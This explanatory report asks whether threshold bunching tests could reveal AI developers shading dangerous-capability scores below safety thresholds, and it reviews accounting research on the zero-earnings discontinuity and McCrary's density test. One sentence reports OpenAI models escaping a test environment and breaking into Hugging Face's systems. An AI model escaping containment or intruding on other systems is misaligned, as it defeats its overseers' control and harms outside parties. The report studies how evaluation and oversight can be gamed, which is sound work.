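# Threshold bunching tests and AI developers' dangerous-capability scores

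## What would it mean for AI risk scores to bunch at a safety threshold?

A bunching test is a statistical check for manipulated numbers. It examines whether too many reported figures fall just on the favourable side of a line and too few just on the other side. Accounting researchers have run such tests on company earnings since the 1990s, usually with zero profit as the line. They find unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits, but still disagree about whether manipulation is the reason.

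AI developers now publish scores that fall near thresholds too. Before releasing a powerful model, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and compare the results with safety thresholds they wrote themselves. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards, which can delay its release. The companies run many of these tests on their own models, much as managers prepare their own company's accounts. A developer might be tempted to nudge a score to the side of the threshold that avoids stronger safeguards, through choices about how to run or report the test. If enough developers did so, scores might bunch just on that side.

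### What developers test

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines it as measuring a model on one or more proxy tasks that give strong evidence about how close the model is to a worrying level of ability. Developers need proxies because they cannot test the harmful act itself. Instead of having an amateur build a bioweapon with a model's help, for example, they can check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen.

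*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the large developers, describes common practices that vary a good deal in cost and realism. The cheapest approach is to run a new model on standard question sets and compare it with an older model that the developer already considers safe, which takes days. A "bottleneck" assessment tests one skill that experts think novices would need to cause serious harm, such as troubleshooting virology experiments, and often compares the model with human experts. For a model near a threshold, this takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. The most realistic approach is to give novices a simulated version of a dangerous project, some with the model and some without, and measure the difference. Such studies are too expensive to run for every model.

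A dangerous-capability score depends heavily on the choice of proxy. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno's 2026 guide for the Washington research institute CSIS, describes two biology studies. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-stage work. A developer could honestly report an alarming score on the written task and a reassuring one in the laboratory.

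Developers usually publish the results in a system card, a report released with the model. OpenAI has committed to publishing its findings with each frontier release. Government institutes and non-profit organisations also test some models, but the scores in a system card come mostly from the company that wants to release the model.

### Thresholds in words and thresholds in numbers

Most large developers have a published safety framework, a document that links levels of risk to precautions. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes several kinds of threshold that these frameworks can use. Some proposed thresholds are based on the amount of computing used in training, and others on the estimated probability and size of harm. The most common kind is the capability threshold, which is a level of ability, usually described in words, at which a developer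 says it must have stronger safeguards.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws, at every level of severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that its Astra model met the threshold. It drew on automated benchmarks, including one on which Astra got a perfect score, and on expert-led tests in which the model broke out of a hardened browser. OpenAI named no score at which it would have decided otherwise, so there is no number for scores to bunch around.

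An evaluation threshold is a score on one test that a developer treats as a sign that a capability threshold may be near. Human performance is a natural choice for this score, because if a novice using the model still does much worse than an expert on the key technical tasks, the developer can argue that the expert's skill remains a barrier. Suppose experts average 60% on a virology test and the developer sets its threshold there. A model's score of 57% would then support the claim that it is not yet dangerous, but 62% would not. An evaluation threshold is a rule-out threshold if the developer treats a score below it as showing that the model lacks the capability.

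Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that AI laboratories implicitly rely on low benchmark scores to justify safety. That justification fails once models reach saturation, when they score so high on a test that it can no longer rule out a capability.

Only an evaluation threshold allows a bunching test on scores, because the analyst has to know how far each score lies from its line. The model at 57% is three points below, and the model at 62% is two points above. No such subtraction works on a paragraph of prose. (A limit on training compute is a number too, and developers could bunch beneath one by training slightly smaller models, but that would reveal something about the size of models and nothing about their test results.)

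### What bunching looks like

The histogram below uses invented data to show 256 published scores on tests that all have an evaluation threshold of 50%. A score of 50% or more crosses the threshold. Each block stands for four scores.

| Score | If nobody shades | If some developers shade |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to under 35% | ████████ 32 | ████████ 32 |
| 35% to under 40% | █████████ 36 | █████████ 36 |
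| 40% to under 45% | ██████████ 40 | ██████████ 40 |
| 45% to under 50% | ██████████ 40 | ███████████████ 60 |
| **Threshold: 50%** | | |
| 50% to under 55% | ██████████ 40 | █████ 20 |
| 55% to under 60% | █████████ 36 | █████████ 36 |
| 60% to under 65% | ████████ 32 | ████████ 32 |

Without shading, the counts rise and fall gently, with no jump at 50%. With shading, 20 scores that should have been just above the line are just below it. Bunching means that there are more observations just on the favourable side of a threshold, and fewer just on the other side, than a smooth distribution would give. The shortage above the line matters as much as the excess below it. Many models might score in the high forties for some innocent reason, but that would not by itself explain a shortage of scores in the low fifties.

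Bunching is also a property of the group of scores, so it can't identify which ones were shaded. Of the 60 scores just under the line, 40 are honest. An outsider who picked one at random and accused its developer of shading would be wrong two times in three.

A developer that wants to avoid extra safeguards needs its dangerous-capability score to fall below the safety threshold, so bunching would produce an excess of scores just below the threshold and a shortage just above it. The pattern is reversed in accounting, where companies want earnings above zero, so earnings pile up just above that benchmark and are scarce just below it. An analyst adapting the accounting test to AI scores would need to look for the excess on the opposite side of the threshold.

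On some of the tests that developers report, a higher score is better. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If a developer set a pass mark for such a test, suspicious bunching would appear above it, as it does with earnings. If an analyst pooled safeguard and capability scores without reversing the sign of one group, real bunching in the two groups could cancel out.

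### Why there has to be a notch

Developers might prefer low risk scores in general, but scores would pile up at 50% only if something changed abruptly there. Economists use the term "notch" for a threshold where costs or duties jump.

As a simple example, suppose an income tax takes 5% of a person's whole income once it reaches $50,000, and nothing below that. Someone who earns $49,999 keeps all of it, while someone who earns $50,001 keeps about $47,501. A person has to earn about $52,632 to take home as much as someone just under the threshold. Anyone who would otherwise have earned between $50,000 and $52,632 therefore has a reason to earn or report a little less, and reported incomes will tend to pile up just under $50,000. If the tax instead rose in small steps from the first dollar, people might still under-report, but they would have no special reason to stop just under $50,000.

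The same reasoning gives a rough prediction for AI scores. Let *T* be the threshold, *s* the score an honest test would give, and *C* the developer's loss from crossing the threshold. Shading a score also brings a loss, through effort, staff objections and the risk of exposure. This loss, *k*(*s* − *T*), presumably grows with the number of points to hide. A developer with a score above the threshold gains from shading only if *k*(*s* − *T*) is less than *C*. The two losses are equal at some distance *d*\* above the threshold, so developers may shade scores between *T* and *T* + *d*\*, but would lose more than they gain by shading higher ones. In the invented histogram, *d*\* is five points, and half of the developers who would gain from shading did so. If crossing the threshold caused no loss, *d*\* would be zero and there would be no pile.

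The written rules suggest that *C* could be considerable for a real developer. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At "Critical", it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough from the existing thresholds or stronger safeguards were in place.

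OpenAI's handling of Astra shows the burdens a developer can take on when a model may have reached a safety threshold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided on August 7, 2026 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and then extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and planned to open Astra's most advanced cyber functions to only a small group of testers at first. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

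Not all of that disruption came from the threshold. In July, other OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks as a result. OpenAI did not say how much disruption each cause produced, so the Astra case shows that crossing a threshold is disruptive but can't be used to measure the size of the effect.

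The AI notch is also less sharp than a tax notch. The heavy burdens come with the capability threshold, which is described in words, but an analyst can look for bunching only at the evaluation threshold, which is a number. The developer's judgement connects the two. According to the Frontier Model Forum, when a model gets past every bottleneck the developer has identified, the developer may adopt precautionary safeguards or just do more assessment. If crossing a line means only another two weeks of testing, few people would risk their reputation to avoid it. The burdens can also begin before the threshold. In June 2025, OpenAI was already adding safeguards and security controls as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology, which leaves a smaller jump in burden at the threshold.

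Developers can also move the notch, since they wrote the rules. In the 2025 revision of its framework, OpenAI said it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic at first committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level of capability, and in February 2026 it released a substantially rewritten policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A company that expects it can relax a rule has less reason to shade a score to escape it.

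### The developer as its own examiner

A developer with a motive to shade its scores can do so without inventing a figure, because scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. The same model will do better on a task with internet access than without it. If the threshold is 50%, a team that gets 53% may look hard for a fault in the set-up and run the test again, whereas a team that gets 48% may see no reason to keep trying. Each decision is defensible on its own, but if enough teams behave this way, scores will shift from just above the threshold to just below it.

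The industry has some protections against this. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most frontier developers separate the people who assess a model from those who build it, and that some also separate the assessors from whoever makes the final decision, to shield them from direct project pressure. Some developers write down their methods and scoring rules before a test begins. That would remove much of the freedom just described, but the Forum calls it optional and sometimes undesirable, because testers often discover flaws in a new evaluation only while running it. Outside scrutiny is also growing. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work as embedded assessors. It described their remit as alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, without mentioning capability scores.

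Developers also have reasons not to report low scores. A model that is very good at finding security flaws appeals to people who defend networks, and OpenAI announced Astra's critical rating and its large gain in cyber ability in the same post. A developer that understates a danger also risks a scandal if the model later causes harm. Outsiders can't easily tell whether these reasons usually outweigh the pressure to score low, and the answer may well differ between companies and between kinds of risk. For example, customers don't seek help with pathogens the way many seek help with code.

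Competition probably strengthens the incentive to shade scores. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this kind of testing mathematically and identifies competition between laboratories as one of two main drivers of its failures, along with uncertainty about how fast capabilities grow. The model also helps to separate shading from ordinary error, because it shows that tests tend to underestimate danger even when everyone involved is honest. It estimates a system's true level of danger, *y*, by the most dangerous behaviour that any test detects, *ŷ*. A test aimed above the true level never detects anything, so *ŷ* can never exceed *y*, and the average error, E[*ŷ*] − *y*, is zero or negative.

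Honest error of that kind does not depend on where the developer set its threshold, so it lowers scores on both sides of 50% and leaves the distribution smooth. A cluster of scores just under 50%, with a gap just above it, requires a cause that depends on the threshold.

Nobody appears to have checked whether real AI capability scores bunch at a safety threshold. Searches of the web and of research preprints posted since 2025 found no published test.

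## What did accounting research find at the zero-earnings line, and does it show manipulation?

Accounting researchers have argued about the shortage of small losses for almost thirty years, using hundreds of thousands of company reports. The shortage in annual accounts has shrunk so much since the early 2000s that some researchers can no longer find it.

### The missing small losses

Earnings management means steering reported profit towards a desired figure, either by skewing an accounting estimate or by changing what the business does. In 1995 Carla Hayn noticed a kink at zero in the distribution of US companies' earnings. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, proposed earnings management as the explanation. Their histogram of US companies' annual earnings from 1976 to 1994 showed unusually few small losses and unusually many small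 profits. A second histogram, of year-to-year changes in earnings, showed unusually few small decreases and unusually many small increases.

Bars in raw dollars would mean little, because a $1 million profit is a good year for a small manufacturer and almost nothing for an oil company. Burgstahler and Dichev therefore divided each company's net income by the stock-market value of its shares at the start of the year. A company worth $100 million that earned $2 million gets a scaled figure of 0.02, which puts it in the same bar as a $10 billion company that earned $200 million.

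They found signs that companies raised their earnings through two components, cash flow from operations and changes in working capital, which includes stock and unpaid customer bills. They also offered two theories of why companies would do this. Outsiders may use a rule of thumb and check only whether a company made a profit. Or people may judge a result against a reference point and feel a loss more sharply than a gain of the same size, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in prospect theory.

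Zero profit is a notch for companies, much as a safety threshold is for AI developers. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, reason that a company that reports a profit may face lower wage demands, get better terms from suppliers and lenders, and have a higher share price. Like shading scores, managing earnings is worthwhile only for those close to the line.

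Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser (1999), in *Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds*, examined quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1996 around three thresholds: zero profit, the company's earnings in the same quarter a year earlier, and stock analysts' forecast. They found evidence of earnings management at all three, and zero profit mattered most.

Their theory also explains how a line can shape behaviour when few people care about it. Suppose a quarter of company boards would have a 40% chance of firing the chief executive after a small loss, and the other boards would not mind. An executive who does not know which kind of board he has would face a 10% chance of losing his job if he reported a small loss, which may be enough to make him push reported earnings above zero. Most executives could then manage earnings even though most boards are indifferent.

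Degeorge and his co-authors also found that companies they suspected of boosting earnings just across a threshold did worse afterwards than a control group. This is what manipulation would produce, because profit borrowed from next year reduces next year's earnings.

Later work confirmed that the break is at zero. In *An improved test for earnings management using kernel density estimation*, Lahr (2014) searched 175,349 annual results of US companies from 1976 to 2010 for the point where the data departed furthest from a smooth curve, without having to specify zero in advance. The point he found was 16 observations to the right of zero.

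### The test, worked by hand

To judge whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, Burgstahler and Dichev compared each bar of the histogram with the bars beside it. If the underlying distribution is smooth, the number of companies in a bar should be close to the average of its two neighbours. Let *b* be the count in the bar under test, *a* and *c* the counts in its neighbours, and *N* the total number of companies. The test statistic is

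*z* = (*b* − (*a* + *c*)/2) ÷ √*V*

where √*V* is the standard error, the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. Writing *p* for *b*/*N* and *q* for (*a* + *c*)/*N*, the variance is

*V* = *N* × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)/4 + *pq*]

The *p*(1 − *p*) term is the chance variation in the bar itself, and the *q*(1 − *q*) term is the variation in the average of its neighbours. The *pq* term appears because a company in one bar cannot also be in another, so a low count in the middle tends to go with high counts on either side. Burgstahler and Dichev left out *pq*, as Lahr notes, which makes their statistics somewhat too large.

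The table below uses invented figures for 1,000 companies, of which 640 lie outside the four bars.

| Scaled earnings | Companies if nobody managed earnings | Companies as reported |
|---|---|---|
| −0.010 to −0.005 | 80 | 80 |
| −0.005 to 0 | 87 | 40 |
| 0 to 0.005 | 93 | 140 |
| 0.005 to 0.010 | 100 | 100 |

The bars on either side of the one just below zero hold 80 and 140 companies, so the expected count is 110 and the shortage is 70. With *p* = 0.04 and *q* = 0.22, the variance is 38.4 + 42.9 + 8.8 = 90.1 and the standard error is about 9.5. The *z* statistic is −70 ÷ 9.5, or about −7.4. Without the *pq* term, it would be −7.8. For the bar just above zero, the same steps give about +5.4. By convention, statisticians call a result significant if *z* is beyond 1.96 in either direction, which chance alone produces about one time in twenty.

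These invented values are close to the real ones. Burgstahler and Dichev obtained −8.00 for small losses and +5.88 for small profits.

The formula is better for detecting a gap than for measuring its size. In the table, 47 companies moved from a small loss to a small profit, but the formula gives a shortage of 70. The benchmark is too high because it averages the two neighbouring bars, one of which gained the 47 companies.

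The test result depends heavily on sample size. Suppose an analyst has only 50 companies, with 4, 2 and 7 in the same three bars. The proportions match those in the larger example, but the statistic is now about −1.65, which is not significant by the usual standard. It just passes the looser cutoff of −1.645, which the analyst could use if she had decided beforehand to look only for a shortage, but the approximation behind both cutoffs is poor with counts this small. Moving one company from the bar above zero to the bar below zero would cut the shortage from 3.5 companies to 2.

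The test also assumes that the counts rise or fall in a nearly straight line from one bar to the next, which they do not do at the peak of a distribution. If three neighbouring bars hold 100, 130 and 100 of 1,000 companies, the middle one has a statistic of about +2.2 even if no company manipulated its earnings. Lahr cites earlier work showing that the method becomes unreliable if the peak lies next to the threshold. This is probably a small problem for earnings, because the median company in his US data earned about 4% of its market value, some way above zero. It would be a larger problem for scores whose natural peak lay beside a threshold.

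### Does dividing by market value create the gap?

Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton argued in 2005 and 2009 that the gap came largely from how researchers had prepared the data. Investors value profitable companies differently from loss-making ones, which distorts any figure divided by market value. Suppose two companies are alike except that one earns $1 million and the other loses $1 million, and that investors value the first at $100 million and the second at $50 million. Their scaled earnings are +0.01 and −0.02. Dividing by market value has put the profit closer to zero than the loss, and if this happens often enough, a gap will appear just below zero.

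Durtschi and Easton also objected to how the sample was selected. A researcher who divides earnings by market value has to drop every company that had no share price at the start of the year. In Lahr's data, that requirement cuts the sample from about 245,000 annual results to about 175,000. If companies with small losses were dropped more often than others, the remaining sample would have too few of them. When Durtschi and Easton plotted histograms of earnings in plain dollars, with bars $100,000 wide, the gap disappeared.

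Burgstahler and Chuk replied that a new research design can hide a real gap as easily as it can expose a false one. Repeating a study with a tenth of the data and finding nothing significant would not show that the original result was wrong. They thought the plain-dollar histograms had a similar weakness, because bars $100,000 wide suit very few companies.

They divided companies from 1990 to 2009 into four groups by size. The median company was worth $7.5 million in the smallest group and about $2 billion in the largest, so $100,000 is 1.3% of the first company's market value and 0.005% of the second's. If the bars are too wide, they include many companies whose losses are too big to hide, which dilutes the gap. If the bars are too narrow, a company can jump several at once, which spreads the gap so thinly that no single bar looks odd. The plain-dollar design also gives most of its weight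 to the smallest companies, because they crowd around zero when the unit is dollars.

When Burgstahler and Chuk kept earnings in dollars but used wider bars for larger companies, they found significant gaps in the three larger size groups and inconclusive evidence for the smallest companies. Lahr used a different method and also found a significant jump in unscaled net income, both in the companies with a share price (*z* = 5.74 for small profits) and in the full set (*z* = 3.28). In the full set, however, the shortage of small losses was not significant by itself.

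Scaling therefore did not create the gap, although it probably enlarged it. Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003), in *Why Are Earnings Kinky?*, reported preliminary evidence that scaling affects the size of the kink and that selection explains part of it. Stock exchange listing requirements, for instance, favour profitable companies.

### Taxes

In 2007, William Beaver, Maureen McNichols and Karen Nelson suggested another cause that doesn't involve manipulation. Profitable companies pay income tax, while companies with losses pay little or none, so tax moves profits towards zero and leaves losses roughly where they were. The researchers made a related argument about special items (one-off gains and charges), which also affect profitable and loss-making companies differently.

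A rough calculation shows that tax alone could produce a significant result. Suppose that before tax every bar near zero holds 100 companies, that profits are taxed at 35%, and that losses earn no refund. Tax compresses the profits into 65% of their former range, so each bar above zero now holds about 154 companies, while each bar below still holds 100. With 1,000 companies in total, the formula gives about −2.1 for the bar just below zero, which is significant even though every company has reported honestly. Real tax law has a weaker effect, because companies can often set a loss against the profits of other years.

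Tax alone would produce a step up at zero with no dip before it, but the data do show a dip. De la Rosa and Niebuhr (2019), in *Loss aversion and the zero-earnings discontinuity*, plotted 189,598 quarterly results from 1985 to 2018 and found a roughly bell-shaped distribution with a noticeable drop just below zero. Tax also does not explain well why the gap in annual earnings went away in the early 2000s, since the top federal rate on US corporate profits was 35% both before and after.

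Degiannakis et al. tested for manipulation more directly. They found a discontinuity at zero in reported earnings, but none in their estimate of the part of earnings that managers cannot easily influence. This fits the manipulation account, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. They had to estimate the managed part and subtract it from reported earnings, which adds estimation errors to every company's figure. Those errors would blur a jump at zero whatever had caused it.

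Burgstahler and Chuk cite three papers that compared closely related earnings figures that had gone through the same data preparation. The papers found discontinuities in the figures that managers had reason to manage, but none in those they had little or no reason to manage. This is some of the best evidence for manipulation, because a flaw in the data should have affected both sets of figures.

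### Bar widths and rounded cents

Lahr criticized the test itself. Its result can depend on the width of the histogram's bars and where the first one starts, both of which the researcher chooses. Some later researchers replaced the histogram with a smooth curve, built by putting a small hump on every observation and adding the humps together. They still had to choose the width of the humps, called the bandwidth. If the humps are too wide, the curve smooths away real features of the data, and the analyst mistakes the mismatch between the curve and the data for a discontinuity.

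His remedy was to let the data set the bandwidth:

1. Start with a bandwidth from a standard rule of thumb and draw the smooth curve.
2. Draw 2,000 random samples from the data, with replacement, to see how much the observed distribution could vary by chance.
3. Find the point where the curve is furthest from the data. If the curve lies outside the range of chance variation there, reduce the bandwidth, and if it lies well inside, increase it. Repeat until the curve sits at the edge of the range.
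4. Compare the number of companies on each side of the suspected break with the number that the curve predicts.

The gap remained significant under this stricter test, though the test statistics were smaller. In the sample most like the original one, Lahr got −10.24 for small losses and +7.57 for small profits with the old formula, and −7.10 and +6.26 with his own method. The choice of method matters more in smaller samples. When Lahr tested each year separately, the gap was significant in almost every year up to 2010 under the old formula, but in no year after 2003 under his own method.

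Estimates of how many companies managed their earnings are less certain than the evidence that some did. De la Rosa and Niebuhr fitted a smooth curve to their quarterly data, excluding the region near zero, and used it to predict how many results should fall there. They estimated that 2,579 small losses were missing and that there were 2,202 more zero or small positive results than expected. They suggest that some companies moved their earnings well past zero, and that others accepted a larger loss so that they could report better figures later. A different curve would give different numbers. Lahr points out more generally that the estimated amount of managed earnings depends on what the researcher assumes about the distribution of unmanaged earnings, which nobody observes.

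Rounding causes a separate problem at the analysts' forecast, because companies and analysts state earnings per share to the nearest cent. If a company with a million shares earns $90,000 against a forecast of $91,000, it has missed by a tenth of a cent per share, but the database records a difference of zero. Rounding therefore produces a tall spike at exactly zero and leaves few observations just to either side. Earlier researchers had found a significant discontinuity at the forecast and attributed it to management of earnings or forecasts. Lahr concluded that rounding and overly wide bandwidths could account for it, though he could not rule out that some companies aimed to hit the forecast exactly.

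AI test scores would have the same problem. Scores on a 20-question test can only be multiples of 5%, so they will pile up at those values, including a threshold of 50%, whether or not anyone prefers them.

### The accruals that did not fit

If managers push small losses over the line, companies with small profits should show signs of manipulation that companies with small losses don't. Dechow and her co-authors looked for those signs in accruals, the adjustments that separate a company's earnings from the cash it has received. A company that sells goods on credit counts the sale as revenue straight away, then estimates how much customers will fail to pay. If it lowers that estimate by $10, its profit rises by $10. Accruals involve many judgements like this, so they are the obvious place to hide a small loss.

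Some accruals result from ordinary business, such as a growing company's need for more inventory. Dechow and her co-authors predicted each company's normal accruals from its sales growth that year and the next, its property and equipment, and its accruals the year before. They treated the rest as "discretionary", meaning open to managers' choice. They estimated the model on US data from 1988 to 2000.

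Companies with small profits had high discretionary accruals compared with companies in general, but so did companies with small losses, to a similar degree. That is hard to reconcile with a simple account of loss avoidance, because a company has no obvious reason to manipulate its figures and still report a loss. The researchers also removed every company whose discretionary accruals had raised its earnings. If those accruals had caused the kink at zero, it should have shrunk, but it did not.

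They suggested two explanations for this result, that the kink might have other causes or that their measure might be too weak to detect the manipulation. They had some evidence against the second explanation, because companies that the US securities regulator had pursued for inflating their earnings were concentrated among those with the highest discretionary accruals. But their best model explained only about 20% of the variation in accruals. Much of the remaining variation must have nothing to do with manipulation, and a few dollars of manipulation per company could easily go undetected within it.

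The companies might also have reached zero by changing their operations rather than their accounting. A manager who expects a small loss can postpone maintenance or cut prices in December to bring sales forward. In *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, Roychowdhury found abnormal activity of this kind among companies with small annual profits. He judged that earnings management fitted the evidence better than the alternative he considered, that these companies were responding sensibly to their circumstances.

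Dechow and her co-authors suggested that a clear goal, such as making a profit, may motivate people to work harder, in which case the small profit is real. De la Rosa and Niebuhr cite research that found more marathon runners finish just under each hour mark than just over it, and nobody attributes this to false times. Thomas Hemmer and Eva Labro showed mathematically in 2019 that honest accounts can also have a discontinuity if managers use earnings as an imperfect signal of whether to keep or drop a project.

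Burgstahler and Chuk define earnings management broadly, to include genuine business decisions as well as accounting choices. A large, real gap in the histogram is good evidence of earnings management in that sense. It is much weaker evidence that the published numbers are false, because a company that earns a real profit through extra effort leaves the same gap as one that doctors an estimate.

More than twenty years later, Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek (2025) write in *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management* that there is still no strong evidence connecting the discontinuity to discretionary accruals. They also discuss a severe critic, Ray Ball, who argued in 2013 that accounting academics were wrong to believe that earnings management is rife. Ball found it odd that auditors, who see a company's books and have good reason to catch distortions, apparently miss what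 academics claim to detect from published figures.

Gerakos and his co-authors used different evidence, based on the idea that managed earnings must reverse. If a company understates its bad debts by $10 this year, it has to record the $10 next year. If it cuts useful advertising, it loses sales next year, which reduces its cash flow. The researchers found that earnings fell back more at companies whose profit had risen slightly without any growth in sales than at other companies. The pattern best matched a mixture of about 65% accounting choices and 35% real business decisions. This helps answer Dechow's puzzle, but it concerns the line at last year's profit, so it does not show what caused the gap at zero.

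### How the gap faded

In 2002, after a run of corporate scandals, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It created a body to oversee auditors, restricted the other services auditors could sell to companies they audited, and required companies to report on their internal controls. In a 2015 paper, Thomas Gilliam and colleagues found that the discontinuity at zero in annual earnings disappeared after the Act.

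Researchers used the gap's disappearance to argue about what had caused it. Burgstahler and Chuk point out that if scaling or selection had produced the gap, scaling or selection must have changed around 2002. Gilliam and colleagues looked for such a change and found none. The incentive to manage earnings, or the ease of doing so, had changed around that time.

However, Dechow and her co-authors found that the discontinuity at zero was already shrinking in data that ended before the Act. Lahr dates the decline from 1999 and finds that the discontinuity was strongest between 1991 and 1994. The Act may have completed a decline that was already under way. Managers may also have turned to other targets. Dechow and her co-authors reported that the discontinuity at the analysts' forecast grew as the one at zero shrank, and proposed that the forecast had become the more important target. Lahr disputes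 the discontinuity at the forecast, and he found no comparable decline in the test on changes in earnings.

Not everyone accepts that the gap at zero has gone. Degiannakis et al. tested US companies from 2000 to 2020 using a method that requires no choice of bar width, and still found discontinuities around zero. Their period begins before the Act, so the early years could account for some of the result.

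Quarterly earnings are a clearer exception. The gap in quarterly figures shrank less than the annual one after 2002 and was still present in data up to 2020. US rules require an audit of a company's annual accounts but not its quarterly ones, so managers have more freedom in the quarterly figures, though they should have less reason to manage them because executives' pay often depends on the annual result. De la Rosa and Niebuhr applied a density test devised by the economist Justin McCrary to quarterly results from before and after 2002, and found that results were almost twice as dense just above zero as just below it.

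Companies publish four quarterly results for every annual one, and quadrupling the number of observations doubles the test statistic even if the gap is the same in proportion. A larger *z* for quarterly earnings is therefore not proof of more manipulation. A gap that persists in unaudited figures but fades in audited ones is more informative. That comparison is also the closest to the situation of AI developers, who run most of their dangerous-capability tests themselves. Quarterly and annual reports differ in other ways, though, since companies have to estimate more of their costs when they close the books every three months.

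Gerakos and his co-authors also found signs of accounting choices in quarterly figures. They compared companies that matched the fourth-quarter forecast, or beat it by a cent, with companies that missed by one or two cents. The first group's earnings held up less well afterwards, and the reversal came through higher accrual expenses. They found no evidence that companies had reached the forecast by changing their operations. This makes sense, since a manager has little time to do that in the last weeks of a quarter but can change an estimate quickly.

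### What remains agreed

Gerakos and his co-authors describe a consensus among accounting researchers that some companies manage their earnings, but find little agreement on how to interpret the statistical evidence for it. Burgstahler and Chuk cite a survey in which 99.4% of chief financial officers believed that at least some firms manage earnings. That belief leaves open how many companies do so, by how much, and whether zero is the line they care about. Burgstahler and Chuk also cite a more useful survey, in which managers said they would accept real costs to the business to meet a benchmark.

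Researchers also agree that US annual earnings before the early 2000s had a gap at zero that was too large to be chance. Lahr, the sharpest critic of the method, found it in his own data. The most persuasive evidence that manipulation was at least part of the cause comes from outside the histogram. The gap is smaller where companies have less to gain from a profit, is missing from similar figures that nobody has reason to manage, and faded when supervision tightened.

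The test cannot identify the companies responsible. Burgstahler and Eames (2003), in *Earnings Management to Avoid Losses and Earnings Decreases*, found that analysts cannot consistently identify them either, although they expect some companies to manage earnings to avoid small losses.

Investors seem to deal with this uncertainty by giving less weight to all results near the line. De la Rosa and Niebuhr found that share prices respond less to earnings news when the reported result is close to zero. They saw no obvious gain in share price from reaching zero. In their model, companies manage their earnings anyway, because investors dislike losses so much that an honest company would look worse than it was. Investors in the model cannot work out the true earnings of any company just above the line, including those that reported accurately.

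## How do density tests work, and how many observations do they need?

The test that Burgstahler and Dichev used on company earnings compares one bar of a histogram with its neighbours, so the result can change with the width of the bars. Economists have since built tests that depend less on that choice, for use with a method called regression discontinuity design. They use the method to study programmes that give people something once a number crosses a line, such as scholarships for college applicants above a certain exam score. Applicants just above and just below the line are probably much alike, so economists can compare how they fare later and credit the difference to the scholarship. The method breaks down if applicants can push their own scores over the line, because those just above it may then be better informed or more determined than those just below. Economists therefore check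 whether unusually many applicants scored just above the line.

The usual check is a density test, a statistical test of whether the density of observations jumps at a threshold. Density is the number of observations per unit of the scale. If 40 scores lie between 45% and 50%, the density there is about eight scores per percentage point.

### McCrary's test

*Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary, 2007) proposed the four-step test that most later work builds on.

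1. Draw a histogram with very narrow bars, and put the edge of a bar exactly on the threshold so that no bar mixes observations from both sides. The suggested width is two standard deviations divided by the square root of the number of observations. For 1,000 observations, that is about a sixteenth of a standard deviation.
2. On each side separately, fit a straight line through the tops of the bars that lie within a chosen distance of the threshold, the bandwidth. Bars next to the threshold get the most weight, and the weight falls to zero at the edge of the bandwidth. The height at which each line reaches the threshold is the estimated density on that side, *f*⁻ below and *f*⁺ above.
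3. Take the difference of the logarithms, *θ* = ln *f*⁺ − ln *f*⁻. It is zero if the two heights match, +0.69 if the density above is twice the density below, and −0.69 if it is half.
4. Divide *θ* by its standard error, and call the jump significant if the result lies beyond 1.96 in either direction.

For *n* observations and a bandwidth of *h*, the standard error is

*σ* = √[ (1/*nh*) × (24/5) × (1/*f*⁺ + 1/*f*⁻) ]

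The width of the bars hardly matters, because the second step averages over many of them. McCrary advises only that the bandwidth be more than about ten times the bar width. The bandwidth matters a great deal. If it is too wide, a straight line fits a curved distribution badly, and if it is too narrow, few observations remain. He gives an automatic rule for choosing it, but thinks it is better for researchers to look at the graph, use their judgement and report how far they departed from the rule.

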